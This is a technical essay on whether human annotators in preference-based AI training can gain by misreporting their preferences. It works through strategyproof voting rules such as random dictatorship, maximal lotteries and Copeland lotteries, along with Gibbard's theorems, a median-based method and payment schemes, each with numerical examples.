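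The other two guarantees are less affected. In the participation proof, the penalty appears once for p and once for q with opposite signs, so it cancels, and the result with reweighted preferences still holds. The guarantee for ST becomes vacuous because it concerns lies that change which responses are in the lottery, and the penalized equilibrium always contains the same ones.

All of these results describe the equilibrium, which training may not reach. Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.008 and the 10,000 steps they used, this bound is about 12.5, which guarantees very little. Their experiments also used a simplified version of the algorithm that the theorem doesn't cover. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a more stable algorithm and proves that it converges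 for a more realistic class of policies.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model with the method of Munos and colleagues, and it came to favor complex and verbose responses. Yet a policy that focused on coherence, correctness and helpfulness would have pleased 60% of the annotators more. They suspect that the choice of opponent caused this. Once the model beat the reference model on every quality, it could improve further only by outdoing itself on complexity and length. An annotator who plans a lie on the assumption that training reaches the equilibrium could therefore misjudge the lie's effect.

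### Lies that spread to other prompts

A preference model, like a reward model, uses the same parameters for all prompts and pairs, so a lie about one prompt can change the result for another. This undermines all three guarantees, because each assumes that an annotator can affect a pair only through her label for that pair.

An extreme case shows how. Suppose five annotators each compare a long and a short response to three prompts, and the preference model can learn only a general preference for length. It then predicts the same rate for every prompt, which is the overall share of labels for the long response. The honest labels are:

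| Prompt | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The model predicts that a majority prefers the short response, so the policy returns short responses to all three prompts if there is no penalty. One annotator cares mainly about the first prompt, where she prefers the long response, and slightly prefers short responses to the other two. She has already voted for the long response to the first prompt and can't vote for it again. But if she also labels the long response to the second prompt as better, long responses lead 8 to 7 in total and the policy returns them for every prompt. She has then replaced the Condorcet winner on the first prompt with a response she prefers, which no single annotator can do when the developer treats prompts separately.

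She could also benefit by abstaining. Without her three labels, the total is 6 to 6, so the long response at least ties on the first prompt, the one she cares about. Her honest labels on the other two prompts count against it there.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with reward models in which a labeler gains a large influence on the final policy by exaggerating her preference for a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. They don't study preference models, but a preference model that relies on shared features could have the same weakness.

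Real preference models also take the prompt into account, so a lie about one topic should affect unrelated topics much less than in the example with long and short responses. Its effect is more likely to spread to similar prompts, such as different questions about the same political issue, and an organized group might want that.

Learning every pair separately would stop a lie about one pair from affecting the others, but the estimates would be less accurate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this approach with learning a reward model when people's preferences fit such a model. With K responses and the same number of labels, the upper limit on the error is about √K times as large for separate estimates, or about 10 times as large with 100 responses, because a reward model can combine evidence from all of a response's comparisons. Separate estimates also leave fewer honest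 labels to outweigh a lie about any one pair. A developer therefore has to choose between confining a lie to one pair, where it has a large effect, and diluting it with other labels but letting it affect responses the liar never saw.

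## Rules that reward honesty and what they give up

A developer who wants honesty to be every annotator's best choice can use uniform random dictatorship, which draws one annotator at random and returns her favorite response. An annotator's report matters only if she is drawn, and then she wants her true favorite at the top. Since no annotator can gain by lying alone, whatever her utilities are, the rule is strongly SD-strategyproof.

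Random dictatorship ignores everything below each annotator's first choice. Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, b, c, a fourth ranks them b, a, c, and a fifth ranks them c, a, b. Four of the five prefer a to b, and four prefer a to c. A maximal lottery therefore returns a for certain, but random dictatorship returns b or c with probability 2/5. Brandt and colleagues use this example to show that random dictatorship isn't PC-efficient. Choosing a for certain instead would help the first three annotators. The other two would be equally well off under PC, since random dictatorship is as likely to give each of them something better than a as something worse.

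### Gibbard's theorems

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) proves that few rules for turning rankings without ties into lotteries are strongly SD-strategyproof. Every such rule picks at random among unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule uses only one annotator's ranking, and a duple rule can only return one of two fixed responses. For example, a developer could draw two responses at random and let the majority decide between them. If an annotator's lie changes the result, it replaces the response she prefers with the other one.

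Suppose the rule must also never return a response when everyone prefers another. With three or more responses, only random dictatorships then remain, for two reasons:

1. The mixture can't contain a duple rule, because everyone might prefer some third response to both members of the pair.
2. A unilateral rule in the mixture must return its annotator's favorite. It can't see the other rankings, and everyone else might agree with her.

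If the rule also treats all annotators alike, it must draw each of them with the same probability.

Random dictatorship can still leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose one annotator ranks x, y, z, another ranks z, y, x, and both value y at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each expects 0.5 from the draw but would get 0.9 from y. Gibbard proves that any strategyproof rule that avoids such losses for all possible utilities must let one fixed annotator decide every time.

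### Lotteries in proportion to scores

The Borda rule is vulnerable to lies because it always picks the response with the top score. If the developer instead returns each response with a probability proportional to its Borda score, honesty is optimal for every utility function. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2024), in *Relaxed notions of Condorcet-consistency and efficiency for strategyproof social decision schemes*, describe an equivalent procedure, in which the developer draws two responses at random and lets a randomly drawn annotator choose between them. If the majority chooses instead, as in Gibbard's example, each response's probability is proportional to its Copeland score, the number of majority contests it wins.

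In an earlier example, three annotators ranked the responses x, a, b, c and two ranked them a, x, b, c. One of the two made her favorite, a, the Borda winner by reporting a, b, c, x. Under these rules, the same lie has the following effects:

| Rule | Her report | x | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to Borda score | honest | 43.3% | 40.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Proportional to Borda score | x last | 36.7% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
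| Proportional to Copeland score | either | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | either | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the Borda lottery, the lie moves probability from x to b and c, which she likes less, and does nothing for a.

Both score-based lotteries return b with probability 1/6, although all five annotators rank it below x and a. This problem grows with the number of responses. If all annotators report the same ranking of m responses, their shared favorite gets a probability of 2/m. With ten responses, that is 20%, and the other 80% goes to responses that everyone finds worse. Brandt, Lederer and Romen prove that with at least three annotators, no strongly SD-strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m. The Copeland lottery reaches this limit, and it is the only such rule that does so while treating all annotators alike and all responses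 alike.

Allowing bad responses a tiny probability adds few strategyproof rules. Suppose a strategyproof rule chooses among m responses and never gives one a probability above (1 − ε)/m when everyone prefers another. The rule must then act as a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With ten responses and a cap of 1%, that probability is at least 0.9.

Weak SD-strategyproofness allows more rules. Brandt and Lederer show that a developer can raise the Copeland scores to any positive power before turning them into probabilities and still satisfy it. In the example, the fourth power gives about 83% to x, 16% to a and 1% to b. The proof mainly uses the fact that an annotator can't raise her favorite's score or lower her last choice's score by lying. If her lie raises the total of all the scores, her favorite's share falls. If it lowers the total, her last choice's share rises. If the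 total stays the same, the response she likes best among those whose scores change loses points. The new lottery is not better for her under SD in any of these cases.

However, this guarantee can mean little in practice. Borda scores also satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the developer could raise them to the 20th power. Burying x would then increase the probability of a from 17% to 85%. It would also increase the probability of b or c, but only to slightly less than one in a million. That increase keeps the lie from being an improvement under SD, but almost any annotator with this ranking would still want to tell it.

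### The Condorcet winner or an even draw

Another simple rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every response the same probability. Brandt and Lederer note that this rule is weakly SD-strategyproof for any number of responses. With three responses and no majority ties, it is the same as the direction-only maximal lottery and is PC-strategyproof.

Brandt and colleagues extend the three-response rule to majority ties. When there is no Condorcet winner, exactly two unbeaten responses get probability 1/2 each, while a single unbeaten response gets 3/5 and the other two get 1/5 each. With three responses, this is the only PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof rule that treats all annotators alike, treats all responses alike, and gives the same result when two annotators with opposite rankings join.

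Adding a fourth response, even one that everybody ranks last, removes the protection against misreporting under PC. Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, b, c, d; b, c, a, d; and c, a, b, d. Because a, b and c form a majority cycle, the rule gives each of the four responses a probability of 1/4. If the first annotator instead reports b, a, c, d, then b beats every other response and wins for certain. She prefers b to the response drawn under honest reporting with probability 1/2 and prefers the drawn response to b with probability 1/4, so she gains under PC. Without d, the two probabilities would be equal. Under SD, the lie isn't an improvement in either case, because she gives up her chance of getting a.

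When there are many responses, the even draw can also return a weak one most of the time. If three good responses out of 50 form a cycle and each beats all of the other 47, the rule returns one of the 47 with probability 94%.

Brandt and Lederer suspect that no weakly SD-strategyproof rule can always select the Condorcet winner when one exists and never return a response that everyone ranks below the same alternative. They prove this for rules that always draw evenly from some set of responses, when there are at least five responses and an odd number of at least five annotators. They also prove that, with at least five responses, no weakly SD-strategyproof rule that uses only majority margins and treats responses alike can exclude every response that everyone ranks below the same alternative. But a rule can come as close to excluding them all as the developer likes, for example by selecting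 any Condorcet winner and otherwise weighting responses by a high power of their Copeland scores.

### Why maximal lotteries can't simply be repaired

A developer might hope to keep the Condorcet winners and change only what the rule does in cycles, so that nobody gains under PC by lying. With four or more responses and an odd number of at least five annotators, Brandt and colleagues prove that no such rule exists. Their proof compares two sets of reports that differ only in annotator 2's ranking:

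| Annotator | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d, c | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | d, b, a, c | b, d, a, c |
| 3 | a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b |
| 4 | c, d, b, a | c, d, b, a |
| 5 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a, d |

Neither set has a Condorcet winner, but one annotator's change of ranking can create one. Let p be the lottery that the rule returns for the first set. For each of the following lies to bring no gain, p must satisfy a condition:

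| Liar and her true ranking | Honest outcome | False report | Outcome after the lie | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: a, b, c, d | b | a, d, c, b | p | p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) |
| 4: c, d, a, b | a | c, d, b, a | p | p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b) |
| 3: a, d, c, b | p | d, a, c, b | d | p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) |

Together, the conditions give p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b). This forces p(c) to be zero and the other three probabilities to be 1/3 each. The lottery q for the second set must satisfy similar conditions:

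| Liar and her true ranking | Honest outcome | False report | Outcome after the lie | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: c, b, a, d | q | b, c, a, d | b | q(a) + q(d) ≤ q(c) |
| 4: c, d, a, b | a | c, d, b, a | q | q(c) + q(d) ≤ q(b) |
| 2: b, c, d, a | c | b, d, a, c | q | q(b) ≤ q(a) + q(d) |

Here q(d) must be zero, and a, b and c get 1/3 each. Now suppose the second set contains the annotators' honest rankings. If annotator 2 reports d, b, a, c instead of b, d, a, c, the reports become the first set, and the lottery replaces c, her last choice, with d, her second. She gains under SD, which contradicts the assumption that no annotator can gain by lying.

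The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding pairs of annotators with opposite rankings, which leave the Condorcet winners unchanged. The question is open in general for even groups, but Brandt and colleagues report that the result holds for even groups of at least ten if the rule's outcome also stays the same however many times the developer copies the whole group.

Six of the seven steps of the proof compare a lottery with a single certain response under PC, and the last step uses SD, so the result doesn't depend on annotators being able to compare complicated lotteries under PC. With four or more responses, a rule that selects every Condorcet winner must therefore allow either a gain under PC that involves a certain response or a gain under SD. Maximal lotteries prevent the first, and the Condorcet-or-uniform rule prevents the second.

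The conflict disappears if every possible set of reports, honest or false, has a Condorcet winner. For an odd number of annotators, *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* proves that the strongly SD-strategyproof rules are then mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that selects the Condorcet winner, provided that every response can win for certain. But a developer usually can't rule out cycles in advance.

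Giving up Condorcet winners isn't enough either if the rule must be PC-efficient. With four or more responses, Brandt and colleagues prove that every PC-efficient rule that treats annotators alike and responses alike lets someone gain under PC by lying. The theorem covers groups of three, five, or at least seven annotators. The argument for eight starts with these rankings:

- a, b, c, d (one annotator)
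- a, c, b, d (one annotator)
- b, a, c, d (three annotators)
- c, a, b, d (three annotators)

As in the proof about strict participation, b and c are symmetric, so PC-efficiency forces the rule to return a. Suppose the three supporters of b then move a to the top one by one, until five of the eight annotators rank it first. Throughout these changes a must keep winning, because otherwise the annotator whose change made it lose could restore it by returning to her old report. Similar steps show that a response ranked first by a majority must always win, and a separate lemma shows that a PC-efficient rule with this property can't be PC-strategyproof.

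### Annotators who see ties

Annotators may also find two responses equally good. If a rule must handle such ties and there are at least four annotators and four responses, it cannot be even weakly SD-strategyproof while treating annotators alike, treating responses alike, and being SD-efficient, meaning that no other lottery is better under SD for some annotators and at least as good for all. Brandl and colleagues first proved this in another 2018 paper, with a computer-generated 14-page proof that covers 47 sets of rankings. They checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. Brandt and Lederer give a proof that needs only 13 sets of rankings and less than two pages, so a person can check it.

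Random serial dictatorship, in which annotators take turns narrowing down the responses, is strategyproof even with ties, but it isn't SD-efficient. Aziz and colleagues show this with four annotators:

| Annotator | Best | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | b | d |
| 2 | b and d | a | c |
| 3 | a | d | b and c |
| 4 | b | c | a and d |

The rule gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each, and c and d a probability of 1/12 each. Under SD, all four annotators would be better off with an even draw between a and b. For example, the first annotator would still get one of her best responses half the time but would no longer risk getting d.

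Allowing ties also rules out some of the alternatives that work without them. Brandt and Lederer report that no weakly SD-strategyproof rule can always select the Condorcet winner when one exists if annotators may be indifferent between responses. They also consider rules that always pick a response uniformly at random from some set and never return a response when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. With at least three annotators and three responses, any such rule that is weakly SD-strategyproof always chooses among the best responses of one or two fixed annotators.

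### Rewards that depend on features

Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a strategyproof method in a setting closer to reward modelling. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, such as length or level of detail, and each annotator has her own weights. The developer wants the highest average reward over all annotators. An annotator lies by labeling pairs as if she had different weights. Since the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula, she can exaggerate a mild preference by choosing the same side more consistently.

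An annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting when the rule maximizes the sum of the estimated rewards. Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). One annotator cares only about the first feature and has weights (1, 0), while the other has weights (0, 1). If both are honest, a has a total reward of 1 and b has 3/4, so a wins. If the first annotator instead reports the weights (1, −1), the total for a falls to 1/2 while b stays at 3/4. Then b wins, and her true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

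In the worst case, one annotator who lies can destroy almost all the value of the policy. In the example by Kleine Buening and colleagues described earlier, an annotator exaggerates her preference for a nearly worthless feature, and the response that wins as a result gives her a tiny benefit and the others none. The example only works if the other annotators' preferences are so weak that together they can't outweigh one person who reports the strongest preference allowed.

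Strategyproof methods have a different drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average reward. For methods that return a single response, they use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule either has a dictator, whose favorite it always returns, or can return at most two responses. The dictator's favorite may be worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, even when another response is worth almost 1 to everyone. If the rule can return only two responses, both may be almost worthless. When rewards are never negative, random dictatorship guarantees at least 1/k of the best average, because each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting her favorite.

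The proof has a gap for policies that randomize. It relies on a 1978 paper by Gibbard for the claim that every strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules. But Gibbard's 1977 theorem also allows unilateral rules that don't always return an annotator's favorite. One such strategyproof rule draws an annotator at random and returns her first or second choice with equal probability. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, each annotator has a different favorite, but all rank the same response second and value it almost as much. This rule returns the shared response half the time. With 100 annotators, it achieves about half of the best possible average value, rather than 1%.

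For rules that use only rankings, a larger example closes this gap. A rule that draws one annotator can't give a high probability to every position in her ranking, so the shared response can go in a position that the rule rarely picks, below responses that are each valuable to only one annotator. A second problem remains for rules that also use the strength of preferences. Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be optimal for every utility function that fits a ranking, but the proof assigns each ranking only one reward function. A randomized method could therefore satisfy the paper's definition of strategyproofness but not Gibbard's.

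### The pessimistic median

To avoid the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own labels, with a range of plausible values around the estimate.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those ranges.

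If a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, and there is no estimation error, the best policy maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. The annotators are in effect voting on whether to maximize or minimize each feature. An annotator who wants more of a feature can change the result only by reporting that she wants less of it, which doesn't help her.

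This protection can fail when features come in fixed combinations. Suppose the only responses are again a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with (3/4, 0), and three annotators have the weights (1, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0.4). The medians are 1 and 0.4, so b wins by 0.75 to 0.7. The first annotator prefers a, which is worth 0.8 to her, to b, which is worth 0.75. If she reports a weight of 0 for the first feature, its median falls to 0.6, and a wins by 0.5 to 0.45.

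Even when the assumption holds, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n labels per annotator, the possible gain from a lie shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The gain also depends on how well the annotator's pairs cover all the policies that training could produce. Ordinary performance bounds need good coverage of only the best policy, but here the others matter too because a lie could lead training to any of them.

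The upper bound on the loss in average reward has two parts, which grow roughly as √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding annotators (raising k) reduces the first part but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must label four times as many pairs (n) to keep the second part from growing, so the total number of labels rises eightfold. This is hard to achieve with preference data in which most people label only a few pairs.

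The first part of the bound also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the group grows, which doesn't happen when preferences are skewed. In the college admissions example, suppose eight students give Pell Grant advice a weight of −0.1 and two give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, so including the advice would raise the average reward. The median is −0.1, so the method leaves it out, and adding more students in the same proportions doesn't change the result. The method resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people on either side of the median feel, so it also doesn't account for the two students' strong need for the advice.

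### Paying annotators to be honest

A developer can instead keep the response with the highest total reward and use payments to make lying unprofitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several recent papers that do this, often by extending the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. In its standard form, each participant pays for the loss her report causes the others.

Making each annotator pay for the loss she causes the other would remove the incentive to lie in the example with two annotators. If the first annotator is honest, a wins and she pays nothing, because the second annotator would also have chosen a. If she lies and makes b win, the second annotator loses 1/2, so the first pays 1/2. Her net reward is then 1/4, compared with 1/2 if she is honest.

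For this to work, the annotators must value responses in money, and the developer must learn how strong their preferences are, not just their order. The developer also has to charge people who normally expect payment for their work, perhaps by reducing their wages. Kleine Buening and colleagues think financial incentives are often impractical. A charge may also fail to deter an annotator if someone outside the process reimburses her.

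Hao and Duan propose a method that adjusts each annotator's influence instead of charging her. As annotators give repeated feedback, the method updates their weights to identify the most accurate one. This suits questions with a correct answer. When annotators disagree about values, the developer has no neutral standard of accuracy, and a method that rewards agreement with the majority could penalize an honest minority.
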